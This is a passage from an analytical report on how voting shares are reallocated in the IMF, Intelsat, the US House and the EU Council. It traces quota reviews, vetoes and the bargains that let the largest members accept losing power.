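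A country whose calculated quota share is larger than its actual share has no right to an increase. The IMF's governors must approve every change in quotas by an 85% majority, whereas the US House of Representatives redistributes its seats automatically after each census. Under the principles that members adopted in 2026 (IMF 2026), formulas "guide" changes in quota shares alongside any other considerations members think relevant.

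### Calculated shares and the American veto

The newest data set, which the IMF (2025) released in September 2025, covers 2011 to 2023. The table uses a simpler calculation, based on rounded 2024 output and ignoring compression, to show roughly where the formula and the actual quotas differ. The third column gives the percentage points that each country would earn from GDP alone. The last column gives the average share of the other three variables that the country would need to justify its present quota.

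| Member | Actual quota share | Points from GDP | Share of the other variables needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.42% | 10.8 | about 13% |
| Japan | 6.47% | 1.7 | about 9% |
| China | 6.40% | 9.2 | none |
| France | 4.23% | 1.3 | about 6% |

China's GDP would justify a larger quota than it has even if China did not trade. Japan's very large reserves count for only 5% of the formula, and its share of world trade is far below 9%. France's share of world trade is also too small to justify its quota.

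With basic votes included, a member's voting share is about 0.029% plus 94.5% of its quota share. To keep its veto, which requires more than 15% of the votes, the United States needs a quota share above 15.84%. It could give up almost 1.6 percentage points of its quota share and stay above that level.

The Boston University Global Development Policy Center's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* concludes that fully applying the current formula would undermine the US veto and nearly give China one. China's quota share would have to rise by up to nine percentage points, and the United States can give up less than two points without losing its veto. Most of the rest would have to come from Europe, Japan and other countries whose quotas are larger than the formula would give them.

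### The 15th review: no increase

Members began the 15th review with realigning quota shares on the agenda. *IMF Quota and Governance Publications* (IMF 2025) lists an August 2017 staff paper on the quota formula and realigning shares, and four progress reports to the governors between October 2017 and April 2019. The governors closed the review on 7 February 2020 without changing any quota. The US Treasury had held that the Fund had enough money, and no increase could pass without American votes.

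The members instead agreed to double the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a set of credit lines to the IMF. The 2010 reform had moved money from these credit lines into quotas. Congress authorised the larger American credit line in March 2020, in its main pandemic relief law. It acted much faster than it had on the 2010 quotas, although the pandemic made money for the IMF easier to justify. NAB loans carry no votes, so the increase did not change the distribution of voting power.

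### The 16th review: 50% for everyone

When ministers met in Marrakech in October 2023, China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, asked for a quota increase together with a realignment of shares, Malay Mail (2023) reported. Japan wanted an increase with unchanged shares, which its finance minister, Shunichi Suzuki, called "the only realistic option". Japanese officials worried that China would overtake Japan as the second-largest member if quotas followed the size of each economy, according to The Japan Times (2023).

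He was probably right about the votes. Context.ph, citing the IMF's account of the proposal, reported that many members would have supported a realignment, but they would have needed 85% of the voting power. The governors approved the equal increase on 15 December 2023. The decision was not unanimous, according to Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas*.

The next table shows what the increase does, with quotas in billions of SDR.

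| Member | Present quota | After a 50% rise | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.0 | 124.5 | 17.42% | 17.42% |
| Japan | 30.8 | 46.2 | 6.47% | 6.47% |
| China | 30.5 | 45.7 | 6.40% | 6.40% |
| Ethiopia | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.06% | 0.06% |

Raising every member's quota by 50% leaves each member's share of the total unchanged. Voting shares also stay the same, because basic votes are a fixed percentage of all votes and grow with the rest. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026) reports that total quotas rise from about SDR 476 billion to about SDR 716 billion.

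An equal increase in quotas still helps countries that borrow, because IMF lending limits are multiples of quota. Ethiopia's current loan programme equals 850% of its quota. The same loan would be about 567% of the larger quota, so Ethiopia would have more room to borrow.

But an equal increase misses a good chance to change the shares. No member's quota can fall without its consent, so in practice negotiators change shares by raising some quotas more than others. Suppose they had distributed the whole 50% increase in 2023 by formula, and both China and the United States had calculated shares of 15%. China's quota share would have risen almost three points, from 6.40% to (6.40 + 7.50) ÷ 1.5, or about 9.3%. The American share would have become about 16.6%, with 15.7% of the votes, enough to keep its veto. Japan would have fallen to third place, and most European shares would have shrunk.

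### Waiting for Congress again

The 16th review takes effect only when members with 85% of total quotas have consented to their increases. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). They included China, Japan, Germany, France, Britain and India, but not Italy, Mexico or the United States. If every member except the United States consented, the total would still be only about 82.6%.

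The 85% condition protects the American veto. If all other members could raise their quotas without waiting for the United States, its quota share would fall to about 12%, and it would lose its veto through an increase meant to leave shares unchanged. In 2010 members protected the United States by tying the quota increases to an amendment. In 2023 they did so by setting the consent threshold high enough to require American consent.

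A second condition is that participants with 90% of the NAB's credit lines agree to reduce the NAB as quotas rise. By the same date, participants with 83.90% had agreed.

Members have already missed several deadlines for consenting to quota increases. The Executive Board can extend the deadline by a simple majority, and in May 2026 it did so, to 15 November 2026 (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). In the meantime the Fund keeps its borrowed money, which reduces the pressure on Congress to approve the US increase. IMF staff described the Fund as adequately resourced when they proposed the extension of late 2025.

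The Trump administration has asked Congress for authority to consent to a larger US quota. The US Treasury's *Treasury International Programs* puts the budget cost of the larger quota and smaller NAB commitment at zero. The Center for Global Development reported that House appropriators nevertheless left out the requested language. The House passed its foreign-affairs spending bill by 217 votes to 209 on 15 July 2026, according to USGLC.

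In June, supporters had also drafted an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would end the authority for about SDR 9.2 billion of NAB credit once the reduction and the quota increase took effect (US House of Representatives, 2026). In April, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, had said she was optimistic that Congress would approve the increase that year (Reuters, *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower*, 2026).

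In mid-October 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said his government was still working to get Congress to approve the quota increase, IANS reported. He also said that the Fund "has sufficient resources to accomplish its mission", which is unlikely to have made the increase seem urgent to Congress.

The 16th review would not reduce the American share, so fear of losing votes cannot explain this delay. This supports the view that control over money and bargaining between Congress and the administration also caused much of the delay over the 2010 reform.

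### The 17th review and the Diriyah principles

When the governors agreed to the equal increase in 2023, they asked the Executive Board to develop possible approaches to realignment, including a new formula, by June 2025. The Board missed that date. In October 2025, the G-24 (2025), a group of developing countries that coordinate their positions on the IMF, noted the delay and supported a more modest plan to agree on general principles by April 2026. The plan came from the chair of the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), whose ministers and central bank governors advise the Fund.

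The members met the new deadline with the Diriyah Guiding Principles, which the IMFC endorsed that month as a guide for the 17th review. Under the principles, changes in quota shares should better reflect members' relative positions in the world economy, protect the poorest members, and avoid "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. The members agreed to work on a new formula but did not choose its variables or set a date for it.

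The rule against excessive change would delay large gains for China in particular. If members let China's quota share rise by two points in each five-year review, it would need more than 20 years to gain nine points. Under the rule, a country that expects to lose quota share also has time to adjust, which may be necessary to get its vote.

The 17th review is due by the end of 2028. It cannot conclude until Congress approves the money for the 16th, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026). Congress can therefore hold up a realignment before members have agreed on one. The World Bank's latest review of its members' shareholdings also ended without a realignment, because too few members supported issuing new shares. The Bank's next review is due in 2030.

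### Why members want different formulas

In the statement that IANS reported in October 2026, Bessent told the IMFC that any change in shares should follow each member's weight in the world economy and rest on a new formula. Pan asked the same meeting for early agreement on a new formula, a clear timetable and a meaningful change in shares, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*. Both governments want to replace the present formula, but neither specified the new weights in these statements. Their interests differ even over how to measure GDP, as shown in the table, which assumes a formula based only on GDP and again ignores compression.

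| Measure of GDP | United States | China | Who would have a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | about 26% | 17.7% | Both |
| The present 60/40 mix | about 22% | about 18% | Both |
| Purchasing power parity | about 15% | about 19.5% | Only China |

The United States has good reason to prefer GDP at market exchange rates, which would justify a larger share than it has now. But any formula based mainly on GDP would eventually justify a Chinese veto. To keep its own veto without giving China one, the United States would need other variables in the formula or limits on how much a share can change. China gains from either measure of GDP, but more from GDP at purchasing power parity. It also has reason to keep reserves in the formula because its own are very large.

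Brazil and India both want larger shares for emerging economies, but they would not gain equally. India has a quota share of only 2.75%, compared with about 3.5% of world output at market exchange rates and more than 8% at purchasing power parity, so it benefits greatly when output is measured at purchasing power parity. Brazil's share of output is already close to its 2.32% quota share, and it trades little for its size, so it would do better if the formula gave less weight to openness. In April 2026 both countries could support the G-24's *2026 Spring Meetings Final Communique* (2026), which called for "timely and meaningful progress" on the 17th review without committing the group to a formula.

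The Boston University researchers found that the current formula would do little to increase the combined voice of emerging economies and would put the voice of the poorest among them at risk. If China's gains came partly from Africa and Latin America, even following the formula exactly could leave most developing countries with less influence.

European governments have long defended the openness variable. The Netherlands has a quota share of 1.83% and Belgium 1.35%, each at least roughly twice the country's share of world output, and both trade heavily for their size. A reasonable argument for including openness is that a country that depends on trade has more at stake in a stable payments system. But openness counts the full value of goods each time they cross a border, so goods that pass through Rotterdam on their way to Germany can add to the Dutch figure even though the Netherlands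 produced little of their value. It also includes trade within the euro area, where members pay each other in a shared currency.

The Boston University Global Development Policy Center (2025) reports that a new quota formula needs 85% of the governors' votes, which gives an effective veto to the United States and to European members voting together.

Japan's quota share would fall if the formula gave GDP more weight, but rise if it counted voluntary loans to the Fund. Japan provides 18.39% of the credit lines in the New Arrangements to Borrow, almost three times its quota share, while China provides 8.70%. The Diriyah principles mention that voluntary contributions help finance the Fund, but members have not agreed to include them in the formula. Counting them would reward governments that lend when the Fund needs money, but would also favour rich countries.

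African members have the most to gain from measures of need. *Reimagining the IMF*, a policy paper written for Brazil's G20 presidency, argues for larger African quotas because of the continent's financial needs and exposure to outside shocks, including climate change. The quota formula's variability measure captures this exposure poorly because it counts swings in money terms rather than relative to the size of the economy, so a small country whose export earnings halve can score lower than a large economy with a mild fluctuation. African governments would benefit more from a measure of proportional swings, a stronger compression factor or a guaranteed minimum share. Creditor countries can object that a quota is also a contribution, and that the countries most likely to need loans are the least able to lend.

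Africa's one gain since 2023 has been a third seat for sub-Saharan Africa on the Executive Board. Members agreed to it in Marrakech, according to AFP's *IMF agrees funding boost, extra Africa board seat* (2023). China supported the seat but treated it as separate from quotas. The new seat gave African governments another director but did not add to their votes. The director who represents Ethiopia and 16 other African countries casts 1.40% of the Fund's votes.

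## Intelsat, where the largest founder's share fell

The United States has kept its veto through every change in IMF quotas. But in Intelsat, which owned and ran a worldwide system of communications satellites, it started with 61% of the votes in 1964, and a new treaty in 1973 limited it to 40% and ended its power to block decisions alone.

### One percentage for costs, ownership and votes

Intelsat began with an interim agreement, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each government either invested in the satellites itself or named a telephone authority or company to do so. The United States named COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created in 1962 to build the system with other countries.

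Each member had a quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. France's quota was 6.1%, so it paid 6.1% of the cost of building the system, owned 6.1% of the satellites and cast 6.1% of the votes. The founders expected to spend $200 million, of which France would pay $12.2 million.

According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AI Governance* (2025), the founders set each country's quota by its expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

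The agreement limited later members' combined quotas to 17% and cut every founder's quota by the same proportion to make room. The table shows the 1964 quotas and what they would become if later members took the full 17%.

| Member or group | Quota in 1964 | Quota with newcomers at 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | 50.6% |
| United Kingdom | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| France and West Germany together | 12.2% | 10.1% |
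| Other European members | 9.9% | 8.2% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Newcomers | 0% | 17.0% |

The United States would therefore keep just over half of the votes however many states joined. Forethought gives this minimum as 50.5%. It gives the starting share as 60.1%, but this is probably a slip. The treaty lists 61.0%, and a starting share of 60.1% would have allowed the American share to fall below half.

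A committee representing the larger investors and groups of smaller ones ran Intelsat. It tried to act unanimously. When it could not, it decided most questions by a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had by itself. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed as many votes as the largest member had, plus another 12.5%. The other members had only 39% between them, so they could not pass any of these decisions without the United States.

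The United States also needed some European support for them. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, which left the Americans four points short. Any one of Britain, France or West Germany could supply the rest.

For some decisions about the first satellites, the extra votes required fell from 12.5% to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The United States and its three non-European partners could then go ahead even if every European member objected. New members weakened the Europeans further, because if they held the full 17% of new votes, they could supply the required 12.5% without any European votes.

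COMSAT, which held most of the votes, also managed the system under the committee's direction. It drew up the budgets, chose most of the contractors and operated the satellites.

### A duty to renegotiate

The interim agreement required the committee to submit a report recommending permanent terms by 1 January 1969, and required the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. Members then had to "seek to ensure" that the new terms took effect as early as practicable, with 1 January 1970 as the target. This was a stronger commitment than Article 109 of the UN Charter, which only required members to consider holding a conference.

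The promise did not guarantee anyone a larger share. The new terms had to keep the system open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give every member some part in setting general policy. The committee could even recommend making the interim terms permanent.

The interim agreement also had no expiry date and would remain in force until a new one replaced it. If the talks failed, the United States, which had the most to lose from a new agreement, would keep its majority and COMSAT would keep managing the system.

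American officials nevertheless doubted before the talks that they could keep the veto. In *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a set of internal government papers from November 1968, Doyle and Miller (1968) judged that permanent arrangements with an American veto were "not obtainable". The United States had already suggested capping each member's share of the votes at 50%. It had also proposed a two-thirds majority for important decisions, which would have given it a veto as long as it held more than a third of the votes.

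European governments had asked for much more a month earlier. They wanted a rule to stop the largest investor, or the two or three largest together, from imposing or blocking a decision by weight of votes. Doyle and Miller preferred to give up the veto directly and keep as many votes as possible, because votes also help a member pass what it wants. They thought a ban on vetoes by any two members would do little harm, since the United States could almost always find two or more allies. They also suggested giving up the veto in return for a guarantee that COMSAT would remain manager for some years.

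The first conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. Abbott Washburn, who later led the American delegation, recalled in Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that the delegation's first chairman, Leonard Marks, expected to finish in one meeting. The talks took 27 months, during which Intelsat grew from 69 members to 79. Washburn remembered France as one of the most difficult governments to deal with.

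One long dispute was over regional satellites. The United States wanted a single global system, while European governments wanted to be free to launch their own regional satellites. In 1970, Japan and Australia broke the deadlock by proposing a package of compromises. A working group used it to draft a treaty, and a final conference agreed on the text in May 1971.

The treaty took effect on 12 February 1973, more than three years after the target date. Its terms required it to take effect within 18 months of opening for signature, and it did so with eight days left. If it had missed that deadline, the interim terms would have continued.

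### The new voting rules

The table compares the main rules of the treaty (United Nations, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981) with the interim rules.

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Definitive agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of shares | Expected use, reduced as newcomers joined | Actual use, recalculated every year |
| American share of the votes | 61.0%, falling to no less than 50.6% | No more than 40% |
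| Important decisions | Largest member's votes plus 12.5%, or 8.5% in some cases after 60 days | At least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all governors except three |
| American veto | Yes | No |
| Bodies with equal votes | None | An assembly of states and a meeting of investors |
| Manager | COMSAT | COMSAT for six years, then Intelsat's own executive |

The 40% cap alone would have left the United States with its veto, because the other members would have had 60% of the votes and needed two thirds. It lost the veto because the treaty added a second way to pass a decision. On a board of 20 governors, any 17 could now adopt a proposal, whatever their share of the votes, so the United States needed three other governors to block one. This gave the Europeans almost exactly what they had asked for in 1968.

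Changing the treaty no longer required American consent either. An amendment first needed approval from two thirds of the states voting in the assembly. It then needed ratification by two thirds of the members, together holding two thirds of the investment shares, or by 85% of the members regardless of shares. With 79 members, any 68 could ratify an amendment that bound the rest. The United States could have blocked such an amendment under the UN Charter or the IMF's Articles.

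Intelsat recalculated each member's investment share to match its percentage of all use of the satellites, measured by the charges that member paid over a recent six-month period. The recalculation was automatic, so nobody had to approve a change in relative shares.

The cap limited votes but not ownership. If the United States accounted for 52% of use, it would own 52% of the system and contribute 52% of the capital, but cast only 40% of the votes. The treaty divided the other 12 points equally among the remaining governors. If there were 20, each would gain 0.6 points, which would more than triple the vote of a governor who represented five countries with a 0.05% share each.

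The American share therefore fell for several reasons. New members could bring it down from 61% to 50.6%, and Washburn recalled that it was still above half during the talks. The cap then cut it to 40% at once if American use was still higher than that. After that, the share would shrink each year without another negotiation if other countries' use grew faster than American use. In 1968 Doyle and Miller had expected the American share to stay above a third for at least three to five years. The 40% limit alone does not show how far the share fell after 1973.

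### Why the United States agreed

The United States could have blocked the new treaty, which took effect only after two thirds of the existing members, together holding at least two thirds of the interim quotas, had joined. The United States had more than half of the quotas, so the others could not reach two thirds without it.

Smaller members had no such power. In *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II*, English (1969) circulated a draft American paper on replacing the interim agreement. The draft concluded that new terms could take effect even if some existing members stayed out, provided they received a fair financial settlement.

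According to Forethought, the United States gave up later influence in exchange for speed and early control. In the early 1960s it wanted a quick success in the space race, and it wanted to start before new transatlantic cables made satellites less profitable and before the telephone company AT&T built a system that served only rich countries. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink. The Europeans therefore accepted a weak position in return for a promise to renegotiate when they would be stronger, and the Americans tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

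The United States did well from this trade. Before it gave up its majority, Intelsat had already made the technology choice that mattered most to the United States, which was to use geostationary satellites. These stay above the same point on the Earth and can work with simpler ground stations. Intelsat launched its first in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969.

This explains the promise of 1964 well, but the decision to keep it less well. By 1971 the United States had already received what the bargain offered it, and delay would have left it in charge. Other pressures must have given it reason not to insist on the old terms.

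European bargaining as a bloc was one influence on the final terms. In 1964 the Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they lacked the technology. Negotiating together helped them win the promise of new terms, but only 30.5% of the votes. By 1969 they had plans for a regional satellite and a common position on voting, which the final treaty closely followed. This is good evidence that the bloc influenced the terms, but European governments were too few to control a conference where, under the American draft rules, each government had one vote.

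At least 50 of the 69 members had joined after the original 19, and their combined quota could not exceed 17%. Under the conference's draft rules, they could have formed a two-thirds majority by themselves. American officials had decided against asking for weighted voting at the conference because other governments would have seen it as proof that the United States meant to dominate Intelsat. Some officials also feared that a permanent veto would alienate Latin America as well as Europe.

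The United States needed these governments' cooperation more than their votes. A telephone call by satellite requires a ground station at each end, and each country had to build one or let someone else do so. Washington also hoped the system would win it friends in poorer countries during the Cold War. Using the default rule to keep its majority against the wishes of most members would have undermined that aim.

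Washburn said that COMSAT's managers recognised that Intelsat would have to become more international as it grew. He was speaking 14 years later, in defence of an agreement he had helped to negotiate. But Doyle and Miller had reached a similar conclusion about the veto before the talks began, so his account was probably more than hindsight.

The United States also lost less under the new terms than the percentages suggest. It could still expect to be the largest voter, Intelsat's headquarters stayed in Washington, and the treaty protected COMSAT's investment. COMSAT kept a management contract until 1979, much as the officials had suggested in 1968, although this does not prove that anyone explicitly traded the veto for it. After that, Intelsat had to contract out technical work as far as practicable, so COMSAT could compete for more work. The treaty also did not restrict satellites that members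 launched solely for national security. Losing a veto over commercial satellites was much less serious than losing one over sanctions or the use of force would be.

The best explanation for why the United States promised to renegotiate later is therefore that it got early control in return. It kept the promise mainly because it needed willing partners and could tolerate what it had to give up.

### What shares based on use left out

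Recalculating shares by use favoured countries with a lot of international traffic, most of which were rich. The minimum share was 0.05%, so 20 of the smallest members together had 1% of the votes. A poor country's share would grow if it made more calls, but not if its population grew or if it came to depend more on the few calls it made.

The treaty gave these countries some representation in other ways. Five or more small members from the same region could share a governor even if their combined investment was below the usual minimum, though only five such groups could have seats at once. Every state also had an equal vote in the assembly, which confirmed the choice of Intelsat's head and voted on amendments. But the assembly could only make recommendations on general policy, and the board ran the satellites.

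The American officials had planned for something like this. They wanted to give the assembly whatever would add to its "prestige and sense of reality" while leaving the main decisions to the board. Washburn thought the developing countries felt well represented in the end, but he was an American negotiator.

Members could also act outside Intelsat. A state that wanted its own international satellites had to consult the assembly, which would advise on whether the satellites were technically compatible and whether they would do Intelsat serious economic harm. Delegations disagreed about whether a proposal that failed to win two thirds of the assembly's votes had been rejected, and the American delegation thought it had, according to the U.S. State Department. In any case, a state could ignore the assembly's advice without penalty.

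The Europeans had wanted this freedom in 1971, but by 1985 the United States was using it too. American regulators had just approved private satellite systems to compete with Intelsat. Washburn said the United States could go ahead even if the assembly found against the systems, though he thought doing so would amount to defying nearly every other country. A large member with few votes to spare on the board could still put pressure on Intelsat by taking its business elsewhere.

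Competition eventually ended the arrangement. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took traffic from Intelsat, forcing it to lower its prices in rich countries and, because it charged every country the same rates, in poor countries too. Forethought explains that the end of the Cold War also removed much of the American interest in paying for a global service.

In 2001 the members transferred the business to a private company, Intelsat S.A. The intergovernmental body survives as ITSO, with 149 member states that pay no contributions. They monitor whether the company meets its duty to serve all countries, and they protect their common interest in certain orbital positions. SES, another satellite operator, bought the company in 2025.

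## Seats and votes recalculated by rule: the US House and the EU Council

The US House of Representatives and the Council of the European Union recalculate seats or votes from population, much as Intelsat recalculated investment shares from use. In both, members who expected to lose from the rule delayed it for years.

### The House after the 1920 census

The US Constitution requires a census every ten years and divides House seats among the states by population, with at least one seat for each state. It lets Congress set the total number of seats, up to a generous limit. In 1920 every state kept the seats it had unless Congress passed a law to reallocate them.

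This caused little trouble while Congress could add seats. *Conflict over Congressional Reapportionment* (Napolio and Jenkins 2022) describes a norm of enlarging the House after each census by enough that no state would lose seats. The House grew from 105 members after the first census to 435 after the 1910 census, and shrank only once, after the 1840 census. A slow-growing state kept its seats while its share of the total fell, much like Germany in the 2010 IMF reform, when its quota rose but its share fell.

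By 1920 the House chamber was so crowded that members had given up their individual desks. Congress would have had to add 60 seats to keep every state from losing any. If the House stayed at 435, twelve seats would move between states, and eleven states would lose at least one: Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maine, Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, Rhode Island and Vermont.

In January 1921 the House rejected a plan for 483 members and passed a bill that kept the total at 435, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Reapportionment Then and Now*. The Senate had not passed the bill when that Congress ended in March, apparently because senators from states that would lose seats blocked it. Later bills failed too.

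Some opponents argued that the war had drawn young men from farms to factories and inflated the count in the cities. A Missouri representative called the census "viciously inaccurate, unreliable and unfair". Ira Hersey of Maine warned that seats would go to cities with "large alien populations". Other members wanted to reduce the South's representation because southern states kept Black citizens from voting, and that demand made a deal with southern members harder. Napolio and Jenkins think that a majority probably wanted some reapportionment, but that no single plan could beat the existing distribution.

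The US Census Bureau's *About the 1920 Decennial Census* attributes opposition to reapportionment to representatives of rural districts, who feared losing power to the cities. Napolio and Jenkins tested this explanation against eight House votes between 1921 and 1929. Republicans from states due to lose seats were about 41 percentage points less likely to support reapportionment than Republicans from states due to gain them. Once the researchers allowed for such differences, members from rural districts were no more likely than others to oppose it. Most of the losing states were rural, so the Bureau's account isn't wrong, but members seem to have been defending their states' seats more than rural interests in general.

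The old distribution became unequal. At the 1920 census, California had one representative for every 311,457 people and Vermont one for every 176,214. About 15% of the House's recorded votes in the rest of the decade had margins smaller than the number of seats that should have moved, though nobody can know how many would have had a different result.

### A new default in 1929

Congress finally changed the default rule in June 1929, with *An Act To provide for the fifteenth and subsequent decennial censuses* (US Congress, 1929). After each census, the president would send Congress the population of every state and the number of seats each would receive if the House stayed the same size. If Congress then passed no apportionment law of its own, the seats would be redistributed automatically by the method it had last used.

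Before 1929, a state that expected to lose seats could keep them by helping to block a bill. Under the 1929 law, it had to get a bill through both houses and past the president. But the law's default did not apply if the president sent the figures late. A later law made reapportionment fully automatic.

The law passed only after its sponsor, Edward Fenn of Connecticut, removed a section that would have required states to draw compact districts with nearly equal populations. State legislatures could then draw districts more freely to protect sitting members of Congress. Napolio and Jenkins regard the removal as the concession that broke the deadlock.

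Their evidence is suggestive. On the final vote, Republicans whose party controlled their state's legislature were 23 points more likely to support the bill than those whose opponents controlled it. But Republicans from states with divided legislatures were 47 points more likely to support it, though one would expect the strongest support from members whose party controlled the legislature. The concession helped Congress make representation fairer between states, but it also let states draw very unequal districts until the Supreme Court stopped them in the 1960s.

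The timing probably helped too. Congress voted before the 1930 census, when members could guess which states would lose seats but not exactly how many, and the new apportionment would first apply in the 1932 election.

After the 1930 census, 27 House seats moved from 21 states to 11 others. The table, based on US Census Bureau figures, shows how many seats five states had then and have now.

| State | Seats after the 1910 and 1920 censuses | Seats after 1930 | Seats after 2020 |
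|---|---|---|---|
| California | 11 | 20 | 52 |
| Michigan | 13 | 17 | 13 |
| New York | 43 | 45 | 26 |
| Missouri | 16 | 13 | 8 |
| Vermont | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Of the eleven states that had faced losses in 1920, all but Louisiana lost seats in 1930. The delay had let them keep their seats for another decade, but Congress then had to make two decades of adjustment at once. Since then, between 7 and 21 seats have moved between states after each census. New York has lost 19 seats since the 1940s through reapportionments that did not require its consent.

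### Equal votes in the Senate

Every state has two senators, whatever its population, so California and Wyoming have equal votes in the Senate even though California has 52 House seats and Wyoming has one.

The Constitution protects this equality more strongly than almost any of its other provisions. An amendment normally binds every state once three quarters of them ratify it. But under Article V, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, even if the other 49 ratify the change.

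The clause guarantees states equal votes in the Senate, not a fixed share of them, so new states can dilute existing states' votes as long as they dilute them all equally. When Alaska and Hawaii joined in 1959, the Senate grew from 96 members to 100, and each existing state's share fell from 2.08% to 2%. The House and the Senate divide votes among the same states under the same constitution, but only the House's division has followed population. The founders' bargain explains this better than any difference in the states' willingness to give up power.

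### Negotiated votes in the EU Council

In the Council of the European Union (EU Council), ministers from the member governments vote on EU laws. The governments originally bargained over how many votes each would have, without using a formula. In 1958, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A law needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

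CVCE's *Evolution of qualified majority voting in the Council* shows that governments agreed on a new table of votes each time countries joined. They often left existing members' votes unchanged and negotiated over the newcomers' votes and the total needed to pass a law. The biggest change in relative votes came in November 2004 under the Treaty of Nice, which gave the largest countries 29 votes each.

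Germany had the same number of votes as France in every version, first four, then ten, then 29. Reunification in 1990 made Germany much larger than France, but both still had ten votes after the next enlargement in 1995. The Nice rules gave some weight to Germany's size by letting any member ask for a check that the governments in favour of a law represented at least 62% of the EU's population.

The Treaty of Lisbon replaced the negotiated votes with a double majority. A law now needs the support of 55% of the member states (15 of 27), and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. If the proposal does not come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the required share of states rises to 72% (20 of 27).

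States that together have more than 35% of the population can therefore block a law, but only if there are at least four of them. Germany, France and Italy together have almost 47% of the population, but the other 24 members can still outvote them. If Malta, with 0.13%, joined the three, they could block the law.

The table shows how much of a blocking minority each of four countries could supply under the two systems. The population shares come from *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (Council of the European Union, 2025) and apply in 2026.

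| Member | Votes under Nice | Part of the 91 votes needed to block | Share of EU population | Part of the 35% needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 29 | 32% | 18.47% | 53% |
| France | 29 | 32% | 15.18% | 43% |
| Spain | 27 | 30% | 10.86% | 31% |
| Poland | 27 | 30% | 8.29% | 24% |

Poland lost some of its power to block, but its position relative to Germany changed more. Under the Treaty of Nice, Poland had almost as many votes as Germany, with less than half the population.

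### What Poland received for its consent

EU governments first agreed on the double majority in 2004, as part of a European constitution that French and Dutch voters rejected the following year. In June 2007 EU leaders met to put most of the constitution's contents into an ordinary treaty. Poland "bluntly rejected" the double majority, according to the European Policy Centre's *A Midsummer Nights Treaty*.

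Poland had joined the EU only in 2004 and had held its 27 votes for less than three years, so a state can evidently become attached to its first share within a few years.

Germany, which chaired the talks, counted 25 governments on one side of the question and two on the other, Agence Europe reported in *25 against two on double majority, says presidency* (2007). That majority could not settle the matter, because every member has to ratify a new EU treaty. The others therefore had to offer Poland something, and they did so without changing the 55% or the 65%. The Council of the European Union's *Brussels European Council 21/22 June 2007 Presidency Conclusions* (2007) set out this timetable:

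- Until the end of October 2014, the Nice votes would stay in force.
- From November 2014 to March 2017, the double majority would apply, but any member could ask for a particular decision to follow the Nice rules.
- From April 2017, only the double majority would apply.

Poland also obtained a safeguard for governments that oppose a law but are too few to block it, based on a compromise that foreign ministers reached in Ioannina, Greece, in 1994. If the opponents make up a large enough part of a blocking minority, the EU Council has to keep discussing the law and "do all in its power" to find a solution within a reasonable time. The Robert Schuman Foundation explains that this was meant to win Poland over. It adds that members can still call a vote at any time, so the safeguard can only delay a law.

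Until March 2017, opponents needed three quarters of a blocking minority to use the safeguard. Since then they have needed 55% of one, which is about 19% of the EU's population or eight member states. The lower threshold took effect on the same day that members lost the right to ask for the Nice rules.

Poland could therefore keep using its old votes for almost ten years after the summit. The delay probably made the new voting rule easier for the Polish government to accept, since only its successors would face the full loss, and the other governments gave up little permanently by agreeing to it.

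### How Spain's weight changed in a year

The EU Council updates its population figures every January, using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. A group of diplomats agreed on the new figures on 4 November 2025, three weeks after receiving them, and proposed that ministers adopt them without debate, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2025). The ministers did so on 17 November. The update still requires a formal decision, but a simple majority is enough, so a country whose share is falling cannot veto it.

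Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2024/3231* (2024), Spain's population counted as 48,630,010 of the EU's 451,028,881 in 2025, or 10.78%. In 2026 it counts as 49,093,546 of 452,162,974, or 10.86%. Poland's share fell from 8.33% to 8.29% between the same two years.

A change of 0.08 percentage points can occasionally decide a vote. Suppose that Spain, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Portugal oppose a law and the other 22 members support it. The five had 34.94% of the population under the 2025 figures, so the law would have passed. The 2026 figures, which took effect on 1 January without any need for negotiation, give them 35.07%, enough to block it.

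Germany, the EU's largest member, had a larger change a year earlier through the same routine procedure. Its share fell from 18.72% in 2024, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023), to 18.49% in 2025. Its official population had dropped by about 900,000, probably because a new census had found fewer residents than earlier estimates.

### Why members accepted these rules

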